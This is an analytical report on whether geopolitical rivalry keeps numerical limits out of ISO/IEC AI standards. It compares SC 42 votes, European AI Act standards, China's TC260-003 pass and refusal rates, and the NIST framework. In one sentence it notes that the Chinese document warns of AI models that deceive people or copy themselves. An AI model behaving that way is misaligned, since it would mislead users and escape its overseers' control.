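The Chinese wording gives China a smaller role in the second group. According to *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (Fu, 2026), China "leads" the development of the 29 but "coordinates and promotes" the 49, through 15 technical bodies. The figures cover ISO and IEC as a whole, and many of the sector standards belong to other committees, such as those on smart cities and water management.

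Neither article defines "leading". It probably means that China proposed the project and supplied its editor or project leader. The standard itself may not exist yet, since one of Fu's examples, on AI in the operation of smart cities, has only just been approved as a project. A Chinese editor also needs the working group's consensus, like any other editor, so leading a project does not mean that China decided what the text says.

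In June 2026 SC 42 had 92 documents published or in progress. If all 29 foundational standards were among them, China would be leading almost a third of SC 42's documents. In October 2024 it held two of the 27 editor posts on the re-appointment list. Either China's share has grown very quickly or the 29 include co-edited projects and work outside SC 42, and both explanations are plausible.

Chinese officials seem to count such projects as an achievement in themselves. Li (2026), in *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著*, reports 505 Chinese proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, across all fields, and 285 published standards that China led. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is central to the AI work. SESEC, which follows Chinese standardisation for European bodies, says in its *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) that CESI runs the secretariat of the national committee that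 mirrors SC 42. CESI's vice-president, Fan Kefeng, also led the 29 Chinese experts at JTC 1's plenary in Chengdu in November 2025. SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025* lists a new group on neuromorphic computing, hardware that imitates the brain, first among this delegation's achievements.

A country that measures success this way wants other countries to approve its projects, so it has little to gain from publicly opposing theirs.

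In November 2026, Fan cited ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an example of influence. China led this standard, which is a framework of processes for data quality, and Fan says EU bodies now use it as a technical reference for assessing compliance. So China has helped to write the kind of standard this argument is about, but so have Germany, Japan and Canada.

### Seoul, April 2024

SC 42's plenaries mostly decide whether to start, extend or reorganise projects. The minutes name any country that objected to a resolution or abstained, and all other resolutions passed unanimously.

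The committee passed 34 resolutions in Seoul, numbered 310 to 343, and only one drew an objection. The United States opposed a second ballot on a proposed Technical Specification about lightweight AI systems, which run on limited computing resources. A second ballot suggests that the first failed because it attracted too few votes or too few experts. The proposed editor came from Korea, a close American ally. SC 42 held the ballot anyway, and the project later joined its work programme.

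China and the United States proposed to work together on another project, a standard for measuring the performance of AI at classification, regression, clustering and recommendation. The committee asked for a ballot on it, with Lingzhong Meng of China and Michael Thieme of the United States as co-editors. Nobody objected, and the project became the new edition of 4213. The two rivals can evidently cooperate on how to measure an AI system, though one would expect them to disagree over setting a limit.

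No one objected to two other projects with demanding subjects either. One was a Technical Specification with requirements for quantifying the uncertainty of AI systems. The other was the functional-safety series TS 22440, which the committee split into three parts, one of them for the requirements. No country raised a concern that this part might bring numerical targets.

In Seoul, the clearest attempt to stop a project came from SC 42 as a whole. SC 7, JTC 1's committee for software engineering, had proposed a standard on testing machine-learning systems. SC 42 agreed unanimously that it would prefer the project not to go ahead, because it overlapped with a document the two committees were already preparing together. Rivalry between committees over their remits can delay a testing standard as effectively as geopolitical rivalry can.

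### Versailles, October 2024

Six months later, nine resolutions drew objections. They are among those numbered 344 to 377 in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). The table lists them after the one from Seoul, and all ten passed.

| Subject | Decision | Editor's country | Objected | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight AI systems (Seoul) | Second ballot on a new Technical Specification | Korea | United States | |
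| Taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities | Nine-month extension | Germany | United Kingdom | |
| Describing machine-learning models | Ballot on a new standard | China | United Kingdom, United States | Australia, Austria, Brazil, France, Korea, Luxembourg, Sweden |
| De-identifying data used in machine learning | Ballot on a new Technical Specification | India | United States | Brazil |
| Data profiles | New Technical Report | Korea | France | |
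| Reliability assessment | Ballot on a new Technical Specification | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States | Brazil, Germany, Luxembourg |
| Template for documenting ethical implications | Ballot on a new Technical Specification | Korea | Germany, United Kingdom | Australia, Brazil |
| Quality models for AI systems | Longer timeframe | Canada | United Kingdom | |
| Quality of generative-AI output data | Ballot on a new standard | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States | Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg, Switzerland |
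| AI in health informatics | Longer timeframe | Japan (co-editor) | Japan | |

The United Kingdom objected six times in Versailles and the United States four times. China neither objected nor abstained at either meeting.

The objections are not what one would expect if rivalry between the United States and China drove them. Of the five American objections at the two meetings, three were to projects with Indian editors, one was to a Korean project and one was to a Chinese project. The British objected to giving more time to projects with German and Canadian editors. Japan even opposed giving more time to a report with a Japanese co-editor, presumably because it wanted the report sooner.

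Nine countries opposed the Chinese project or abstained, more than for any other resolution. One of them was Korea, which abstained on nothing else. Distrust of China might explain this, although eight countries opposed or abstained on the generative-AI project with an Indian editor, which had twice as many outright objections as the Chinese one. Brazil's abstentions probably mean little, since it abstained on all six requests for a ballot on new work, including the one on human-machine teaming that nobody opposed.

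The ten requests for such ballots at the two meetings show a different pattern. Seven had only an Asian editor (three from India, two from Korea, one each from China and Japan), and six of these drew objections. The other three, which respectively had a German editor, an editor from the OECD, and the Chinese-American pair, drew none. If the six contested requests had been chosen at random from the ten, the chance of all six being among those seven would be one in 30.

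That calculation is weaker than it looks, because the pattern was visible before anyone calculated the odds, and five of the six contested requests came from the same week. The proposals may also have differed in quality. Still, the pattern would fit a contest between established and ambitious newer participants at least as well as one between the United States and China. India in particular wants more influence. When it hosted the next plenary in New Delhi in 2025, a senior official stressed that it was ready for a greater role in AI standards, according to Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership*.

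The minutes record no reasons for any objection. The United States was co-editing a measurement standard at the time, and had let the requirements for uncertainty and functional safety through without objecting. This is evidence against reading the opposition to reliability assessment and to the quality of generative-AI output as Western resistance to measurement, although these two subjects come closest to what AI systems do.

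I think workload is a more likely motive than resistance to measurement, at least for the British. A country that objects to extending deadlines and to starting new projects may think the committee is doing too much. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 lists "call fatigue" and the difficulty of expanding the programme while finishing existing work among its challenges, and has since set up a group on best practices for new proposals. Another possible reason is overlap with existing standards, which SC 42 itself gave as its reason for opposing SC 7's project.

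China's silence is also ambiguous. China may have liked every proposal, or avoided public opposition in the hope that others would spare its own projects. It may also have preferred to raise objections in the working groups, where they would not appear in the minutes. Mueller and Yoo's account of closely coordinated Chinese participants is consistent with either of the last two explanations, but there is no evidence from SC 42 for either yet.

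The main weakness of these votes as evidence is that none concerned a clause in a draft. The committee was deciding whether to ask for a ballot, grant more time or register a report. None of the titles and scopes mentions a pass level, so nobody could vote for or against one. A country may support a project on reliability and later oppose every numerical requirement in it, or oppose the project as premature and then help make the text stricter.

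Both meetings also took place before the United States published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. An American delegation that follows the plan's position on authoritarian influence might now object to more Chinese projects than it did in 2024.

The objections do not seem to have stopped many of the proposals. By September 2025 the new areas in SC 42's work programme included model descriptions, data profiles and the quality of generative-AI output, the proposal that had drawn the most objections in Versailles. The summary of new areas does not mention de-identification, reliability or the ethics template by name, but it lists "resilience assessment", which may be the reliability project under another title. Some of the missing proposals may have failed in the later ballot, or the summary may be incomplete.

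### Ballots on SC 42 documents

The most useful of the few formal ballot results is for TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias, because it was a vote on a finished text. Filip reports 28 votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions. The committee had extended the project to 36 months to allow for this second ballot, which it coordinated with the European committee, JTC 21.

Of the 29 votes counted, 97 per cent were in favour. The text does not say how much bias is acceptable, so this near-unanimity may only mean that the drafters had left out anything controversial, as it could in the committee of seven. Eleven countries abstained, more than a quarter of those taking part, which suggests that many had no strong view or had not followed the work.

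The second result shows more disagreement. SC 42 held an internal ballot on whether to launch a new proposal on managing the risks of generative AI, and 23 countries voted in favour, six against, with 11 abstentions:

23 / (23 + 6) = 79.3 per cent in favour

Under a two-thirds rule, four of the 23 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat the proposal. It succeeded, and by September 2025 the new areas of work included the risks of generative AI.

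This may be the guideline on generative-AI risks, such as deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models, that Xinhua says China developed jointly with several other countries. If so, China was promoting a safety document that six countries did not want SC 42 to start. Without their names and reasons, we cannot tell whether they distrusted the sponsor, thought ISO/IEC 23894 already covered the subject, or thought it was too early to start. In any case, the document will be guidance, so even its supporters were not proposing a limit.

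Only the outcome of the vote on ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard, is public. The cover of the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023) shows that the final vote ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023. ISO and IEC published the standard that December, so it passed both tests, but the margin could have been anything from unanimity to a single vote. Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006* reports that the DIS vote in October 2024 on ISO/IEC 42006, which covers the bodies that certify against 42001, approved it to move to a final draft. That result usually indicates technical changes, but Genorma does not show which country asked for them.

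Better voting records exist elsewhere in JTC 1. A working group of SC 22, the committee for programming languages, posts its ballot reports on a public website. ISO/IEC's *Report of voting* (2025), on a project about vulnerabilities in Fortran programs, lists each country's vote, whether it sent comments and whether it would take part in the work. A similar report on SC 42's generative-AI ballot would identify the six opponents, and one on the DIS vote for ISO/IEC 42001 would show whether the United States and China voted the same way.

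## What AI standards require when rivals have no vote

Europe, China and the United States have each produced AI standards or guidance on which no rival state could vote. These texts give some idea of what SC 42 would have written without rival states among its members, which the committee's own votes cannot show. If rivalry keeps limits out of SC 42's documents, these texts should contain some, but so far only the Chinese one does.

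### A European committee with a law behind it

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Their members are the national bodies of 34 countries, from Iceland to Türkiye, so neither the United States nor China has a vote. American companies still have some influence, because experts join through the national bodies, and Corporate Europe Observatory found employees of American firms among these experts.

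Unlike SC 42, JTC 21 writes standards to support a law. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. If the Commission finds a standard adequate, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then show that the company's system does not comply, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

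Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors, as the European Ombudsman notes. The Commission does not write the standards, but it evaluates the results. *European standardization in flux* describes robust tactics the EU can use to influence standard-setters, and warns that using them could damage the system's legitimacy. Unlike the European standard-setters, SC 42 faces no regulator that can refuse its work.

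### What the international standards lacked

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, advised against relying on ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 for the AI Act, although adopting them could have saved JTC 21 years of work. Its main objection, in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects individuals.

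The second objection is that the international standards mainly address organisations, while the Act regulates products. The Joint Research Centre wanted standards that cover each AI system from conception to use on the market, with requirements precise enough to verify.

It does not mention 23894 by name, but its criticism of ISO/IEC's approach to risk clearly applies. 23894 also contains only guidance, so it cannot give a presumption of conformity. The Joint Research Centre judges that the objectives and approach of 42001 are misaligned with the Act, but that some of its clauses are worth reusing.

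The criticism had been milder a year earlier. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of what the law required, and that planned European standards would fill many of the gaps.

None of these objections concerns the lack of numerical limits in the international standards. The Joint Research Centre thinks it may not be possible to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It instead wants general requirements that make each company show that its own measures and thresholds are appropriate. This matters for the rivalry explanation because the Commission's scientists had no reason to spare American or Chinese companies and still did not ask for a universal limit.

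They also report that European experts often found it hard to agree on which new standards to write and what these should cover, which caused delays. The experts had this trouble even though neither China nor the United States was a member of the committee. A year later, CEN and CENELEC abandoned their usual consensus process for the AI standards.

In 2024, JTC 21 decided to write its two most important technical standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, alone rather than jointly with ISO and IEC. It did so because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). That phrase probably refers to the AI Act, but a committee that wanted to avoid arguments with rival states could also have used it.

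### The standard on quality management

The first result was a European standard on quality management, which covers many of the same topics as 42001. The draft released for public comment, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), borrows heavily from the international text. Several clauses are modified versions of clauses in 42001, and one, on keeping records of failures, is identical.

The European draft has a different purpose, though. In it, "quality" means compliance with the law, and risk has the safety engineers' narrower meaning, extended to fundamental rights. It applies to providers, the companies that place an AI system on the market or put it into service under their own name. Even if a provider's own risk assessment shows no need for one of the Act's essential requirements, the provider cannot leave it out. It can choose how to comply, but if it does not use a cited standard or an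 official specification, it must produce objective evidence that its own method meets the requirement.

The draft is also stricter about tests. A provider's test plans must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results, and the provider must complete validation before the system goes on the market. The maker of the pneumonia tool would have to write its F1 threshold of 0.80, or something equally checkable, into its plan. But the draft does not set the threshold itself. If the company chose 0.60 instead, an assessor could object that this falls short of the "appropriate" accuracy that the Act demands, but they would be arguing over what "appropriate" means.

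The draft gives providers fixed deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the authorities: two days if it involves critical infrastructure, ten days if someone has died, and 15 days otherwise. Legislators chose these deadlines for the AI Act, and the committee copied them. The deadlines don't limit how often a system may cause a death.

In a few places the European draft is weaker than 42001. One of the controls in 42001 requires a process through which people can report concerns about the organisation's role in an AI system, unless the organisation can justify excluding that control. Under the European draft, a provider "can" set up such a process but does not have to. European law already protects whistleblowers, so the committee may have thought a requirement unnecessary. The draft also recommends, but does not require, that providers consider consulting the people whose rights are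 at stake and that they deal with environmental effects.

JTC 21 also narrowed the definition of a requirement, and no rival state had a vote on the change. It removed the words "generally implied", which an auditor could have used to argue that an injury is a nonconformity. The change is sensible for a standard about legal compliance, since companies need to know exactly what the law obliges them to do, but anyone comparing the two texts line by line would count it as a loss.

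According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, the finished standard was adopted on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July as the first standard in support of the AI Act. The standard can create a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed the text and cited it in the Official Journal.

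### The draft on risk management

A limit on harm would fit more naturally in the standard on risk management. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and expressly excludes risks to organisations. It builds on established product-safety methods. Because it sets requirements, it is considerably stronger than ISO/IEC 23894.

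The process starts with the intended purpose of the system and its foreseeable misuse. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the risks and compares them with criteria for what is acceptable. It then reduces the risks, checks that the measures work, and evaluates the remaining risks individually and overall. Separate clauses cover testing, including tests under real-world conditions, and collecting information after the system is on the market. One annex covers how to set acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights, a difficult subject on which an engineer would find little help in 23894.

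The provider then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft requires it to establish objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

That phrase probably does not come from rivalry over AI, because the same words appear in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The standard, *Medical devices* (2019), covers the process for everything from bandages to pacemakers. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify levels. Limits appear mostly in standards for particular devices. ISO 15197, for instance, requires 95 per cent of a home glucose meter's readings to be within 15 per cent of the laboratory value at higher glucose concentrations.

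Galisai (2026), in a white paper from Sapienza University in Rome, proposes the same arrangement for AI. Horizontal standards would define the process and the evidence that companies must keep, while sector profiles would set thresholds and acceptance criteria. Galisai reasons that an AI system is usually one component of a larger system, such as a hospital's diagnostic service, so the acceptable error rate depends on the other components. This supports the view that SC 42's broad remit, rather than its membership, accounts for the missing limits. JTC 21, where the rivals have no vote, has a similar remit and has reached a similar result.

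The draft on risk management is at a much earlier stage than EN 18286. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), the committee finished it in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, with a revised scope, before any public enquiry. The enquiry began in May 2026. In Germany, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) invited comments until 11 November, so the committee may still change the text. CEN-CENELEC plan to publish it in March 2027.

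Another European document could still set a limit. JTC 21 originally combined accuracy and robustness in one part of its trustworthiness standard, but DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a separate accuracy project that began only in August 2026. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme for standards experts, has a page also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, which gives the scope as requirements and guidance on accuracy for all sectors. The scope mentions no threshold, and given the Joint Research Centre's advice, a single threshold for all high-risk systems seems unlikely. Standards for narrower technologies, such as computer vision, seem more likely to contain thresholds.

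### What Europe's adoption of 42001 means

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard "without any modification" on 13 March 2026, while JTC 21 was writing its own standard on quality management. ISO/IEC 23894 had already become a European standard in 2024.

The approval of ISO/IEC 42001 required all 34 national bodies to publish or endorse the identical text as a national standard by September 2026, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard by the same date. A company in Lyon or Warsaw can therefore follow 42001 as a French or Polish standard. It is not obliged to, though its customers may ask for a certificate more often.

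Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission requested a separate standard on quality management because the goals and definitions of 42001 do not match those of the Act. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office had already described 42001 as not fully aligned in May 2024. The European edition of 42001 also lacks the annex that maps a harmonised standard's clauses to the law.

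A company with a 42001 certificate can probably reuse some of that work when it prepares for the Act, because it will already have roles, records and reviews, which the European standard also requires. But it could not present the certificate as proof that a particular product complies.

Europe adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, but that is weak evidence that it endorsed the standard's level of ambition. The main benefit of adopting an international standard is having the same text as everyone else, and the Europeans could leave this one alone because they were writing their own for legal purposes.

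### China's pass rates

China has set pass rates for AI systems, which neither SC 42 nor JTC 21 has done. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements for generative-AI services (the Chinese word for security, *anquan*, also means safety). The document became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

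Both documents apply to services for the public in China. The table shows the main tests in TC260-003, and the national standard keeps the same basic approach.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by human review | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by keywords or classifiers | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
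| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

A company could easily meet the requirement in the second-to-last row by building a chatbot that refuses nearly everything, but the last row rules this out.

The sample sizes are large enough to be meaningful. A model that gives acceptable answers 88 per cent of the time has only about a 3 per cent chance of reaching 90 per cent on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, while one that does so 92 per cent of the time has about a 99 per cent chance. But a pass rate of 90 per cent still allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which would be alarming if the questions were about nerve agents.

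TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group contains eight breaches of "core socialist values", beginning with incitement to subvert state power and including separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. The second contains nine risks of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age. The other three groups cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights such as privacy and reputation, and inaccuracy in services that need to be accurate, such as medical advice. The questions a model should refuse come from the first two groups.

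TC260-003 advises providers to watch for longer-term dangers, including models that deceive people or copy themselves and the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass rate for any of these.

Providers can also influence the tests more easily than one would guess from the figures. Each provider builds its own question bank, subject to rules on size and coverage, and can do the assessment itself or hire someone. Two companies could therefore both report 95 per cent after asking questions of very different difficulty. However, the authorities have their own questions and test models before they allow a public launch.

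The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended rather than compulsory. It still has considerable force in practice, because rules that took effect in August 2023 require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion, and TC260-003 set out how to assess them.

A Chinese committee without foreign votes has therefore written limits, as the rivalry explanation predicts. But the standard's contents suggest why such limits would fail internationally even among countries that do not compete over AI. If China proposed this standard to SC 42, Norway or Brazil would probably object to its list of prohibited content before anyone discussed the 90 per cent limit, and that disagreement about political values would be enough to block the standard.

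The Chinese standard also shows that a government can set numerical limits before test methods mature, if it is determined to. China set its limits early, using keyword lists, classifiers and human reviewers, and revised the document a year later. The result may be a poor measure of safety.

### The American framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST consulted companies, researchers and the public, then decided on the text without a vote by foreign states or anyone else. If rivalry were the main cause of generic content, this framework should be quite specific.

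The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is at least as generic as ISO/IEC 42001. It has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibilities and sets policies, works out the context and possible effects of an AI system, chooses ways to measure the risks, and then decides what to do about them. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation shows a system to be safe before deployment, with the remaining risk within the organisation's tolerance. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the organisation sets that tolerance itself.

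A companion document on generative AI followed in July 2024. It is more concrete, listing 12 risks (including help with chemical and biological weapons) and more than 200 suggested actions, but it contains no pass rates either.

The framework's legal origin explains much of this. Congress ordered NIST to write a voluntary framework, and NIST does not regulate AI companies, so it could not have set a binding limit regardless of who took part.

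A single government can also weaken its own text, and a change of government can remove content from a national document faster than any foreign vote could. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework.

### Comparing the cases

| Text | Who votes or decides | Legal mandate | Kind of content | Numeric thresholds for AI systems |
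|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 | National bodies, including those of the United States and China | None | Management-system requirements; guidance on risk | None |
| EN 18286 and prEN 18228 | National bodies of 34 countries, without the United States or China | Written at the Commission's request to support the AI Act | Management-system and process requirements | None in the drafts; the provider sets its own |
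| TC260-003 and GB/T 45654-2025 | A Chinese national committee | Support binding rules on public generative-AI services | Process and performance requirements | Yes, for training data, answers and refusals |
| NIST framework | NIST, after public consultation | Congress ordered a voluntary framework | Process guidance | None |

Comparing the NIST framework with SC 42's standards is the most useful way to judge the effect of rivalry, because neither is backed by binding law. Rivals had no vote on the NIST framework, yet its limits are not visibly different from those in SC 42's standards. The comparison is imperfect because American companies advised NIST and also help to write SC 42's standards, and NIST took its definition of risk partly from ISO 31000. The framework may be generic partly because of these shared sources.

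The main difference between the NIST framework and the European standards is the law. No rival state voted on either, but the European texts impose duties, concentrate on harm to people and require checks before a product is sold. Legal mandate explains these additions better than the absence of rivals does, because JTC 21 needed almost all of them to match the wording of the Act. The Act gave JTC 21 no limits to copy. It leaves a provider's risk management to determine what counts as "effective" human oversight or "appropriate" data for its product, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024.

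Europe and China both have a law, and rivals have no vote on the standards in either place, yet they reached opposite results on limits, so neither factor can explain the difference. Scope is a better candidate, since China was regulating one type of service and JTC 21 has to cover everything from exam grading to medical devices. It also helped that the Chinese government already had a list of what it wanted to prohibit. A European committee deciding how many discriminatory rejections a hiring tool may produce has no such list, and would be making a decision that many people think belongs to a parliament or a court.

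These cases are enough to reject the strong form of the rivalry explanation, in which limits appear once the rivals leave. They do not rule out a weaker form, in which a committee may need a law, a narrow subject and no rivals before it can agree on a limit. China is the only case here with all three. The results would be the same if the law and the narrow subject were enough and the absence of rivals made no difference.

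Telling these apart would require a text on a narrow subject, with legal force, on which rival states did vote. The nearest example is UN Regulation 157, on cars that keep their lane without the driver's help. The governments that adopted it in June 2020 included Russia, Japan and members of the European Union. The original version limits the system to 60 kilometres per hour and, except in emergencies, gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. Hostile governments can therefore agree on numerical limits for an automated system if the subject is narrow and they need common rules to sell cars. But the United States and China, the two rivals that matter most in SC 42, had no vote because neither had joined the underlying agreement.

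## Whether management-system standards make organisations safer

The rivalry explanation rests on the assumption that AI standards would protect people better if they contained limits. Dilution, the loss of binding or testable content between an earlier and a later draft, harms safety only if that assumption is true. In some fields it probably isn't, because a duty to manage risks well can achieve more than a limit nobody can check. There is a developed theory of when this happens, and a fair amount of evidence on older management standards for pollution, quality and workplace safety.

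### When to prescribe management instead of results

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three things a regulator can prescribe: the technology a firm uses, the results it achieves, or the way it plans. For a factory that handles a toxic solvent, the regulator could require a particular ventilation system, limit how much solvent workers breathe in, or make the factory analyse its hazards and write its own procedures.

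The right kind of regulation depends on what the regulator can easily find out. Prescribing a technology works when firms operate in similar ways and their methods change little, since one solution suits them all. Limiting results works when somebody can measure them. If firms differ widely and their results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer recommend regulating management, because firms usually know much more than any regulator about what could go wrong in their own plants.

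Their main example is meat safety. American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. Laboratory tests can, but they cover only a few samples, and perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also vary too much to follow one set of instructions. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore told processors to identify where contamination could occur, choose the points where they could control it, and set and monitor a limit at each one. Each plant sets its own limits, much as a company does under ISO/IEC 42001.

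Besides relying on planning, the department set limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli* in the meat, so a regulator can adopt management rules and still keep limits.

### Applying the two conditions to AI

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI meets both conditions. Its uses range from film recommendations to cancer screening, models change quickly, and the harmful outputs can be too numerous or too hard to define for an outside regulator to monitor. They make exceptions for narrow tasks, arguing that a car's braking system should have to pass the usual braking test whether or not it uses AI. They also accept specific rules for well-understood dangers, such as requiring a chatbot to respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

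The table applies the two conditions to several cases. Apart from the brakes, the judgements are debatable.

| Case | Can an outsider measure the harm? | How alike are the systems? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes that use AI | Yes, on a test track | Fairly alike | A limit on stopping distance |
| A tool that looks for pneumonia in X-rays | Mostly, by comparison with confirmed diagnoses | Different designs, same task | A limit on missed cases |
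| Chatbots that might help someone build a weapon | Partly, since attackers keep finding new prompts | Fairly alike, but changing fast | A test with a provisional limit, plus management rules |
| Chatbots and all the harm they might do | No | Used in very different ways | Management rules |
| Every AI system in every sector | No | Hardly alike at all | Management rules |

ISO/IEC 42001 has the scope in the last row. On this theory, SC 42 therefore chose the right type of document, and a committee of close allies should have chosen it too. The theory gives much less support for omitting limits for the scopes in the first two rows. By Coglianese and Lazer's own criteria, a committee that replaced a workable limit on missed pneumonia cases with an annual review would have weakened the standard.

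The developers of the most advanced models are few and use broadly similar methods, which makes them more alike than meat plants are. But Coglianese and Lazer also require stability over time before prescribing a technology, and these methods change too fast.

The theory has a serious weakness, which its proponents acknowledge. When nobody can measure results, it is also hard to say what good management is. An auditor who cannot tell whether a chatbot is safe will struggle to judge the company's plan for making it safe.

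The theory is also about legal requirements. A meat plant must comply with them, and government inspectors visit it, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary and the company chooses and pays its auditor. Coglianese and Lazer expect auditors in that position to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors.

### Results where management rules were law

In early results from the United States, *Salmonella* became 10 to 60 per cent less common, depending on the type of meat, after the Department of Agriculture introduced its rules. The department introduced limits on *Salmonella* at the same time, so these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from planning.

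Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997. Much of that period came before the two federal rules on managing the risk of chemical accidents, which date from 1992 and 1996.

A Massachusetts law required firms to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out their plans. Their use of these chemicals fell by 41 per cent between 1990 and 1999, and toxic emissions in the state fell by 87 per cent. However, many other New England states also reduced emissions faster than the national average, without a comparable law. Coglianese and Crum cite later research by Lori Bennear that found reductions in toxic air pollution in states with planning laws, which is better evidence than one state's figures.

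The enforcement records are less encouraging. When the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. In 42, the hazard analysis, on which the whole approach depends, was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could check only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was sound.

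Coglianese and Lazer also describe a firm's incentive to leave hazards out of its plan. The firm's inside knowledge is most valuable for hazards that an inspector would never notice, but those are also the ones it can omit with the least risk of being caught. An AI developer has the same incentive if its staff find a dangerous behaviour that is expensive to fix and that outsiders are unlikely to discover.

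### Whether certificates attract safe firms or make firms safer

Studies of voluntary standards are also subject to a selection effect, because firms choose whether to seek a certificate and those that do may have been safer to begin with. This may not matter to a buyer who only wants a safe supplier, but it means that a better safety record among certified firms does not show that the standard prevents accidents.

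Suppose that one group of factories has four injuries per 100 workers a year, obtains certificates, and then has three. Similar factories without certificates go from 5 to 4.5 over the same period. The certified group ends up 1.5 injuries lower, but it was already 1 lower at the start. The estimated effect of certification is the difference between the two changes:

(3 − 4) − (4.5 − 5) = −0.5 injuries per 100 workers

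The certificate accounts for only a third of the final gap, assuming both groups would otherwise have improved at the same pace. That assumption is doubtful if, for example, the certified factories hired better safety managers in the same year.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) applied this method to OHSAS 18001, a workplace-safety standard that formed the basis for ISO 45001. They combined records up to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They then matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about as likely to seek a certificate.

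The study found that workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, and that certification reduced the number of cases by an estimated further 20 per cent. Cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties fell by 24 per cent. This is the best evidence that a management-system standard can prevent harm. But employers report these injuries themselves, so part of the fall could come from changes in what they record. Better record-keeping could equally have hidden some of the improvement.

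The benefit may be larger in complicated workplaces. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified, publicly listed American manufacturers. Safety improved more after certification where operations were complex and tightly coupled (a fault in one part quickly affects others). This is mildly encouraging for AI, which companies often build into complicated systems, although neural networks are harder to inspect than production lines.

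### The Spanish survey

*OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) found a much weaker link, using a Spanish government survey of 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified. The table shows average accidents per 1,000 employees.

| Type of accident | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, all sectors | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious, all sectors | 0.80 | 1.27 |
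| Fatal, all sectors | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Minor, construction | 104.6 | 185.6 |
| Serious, construction | 0.64 | 5.33 |

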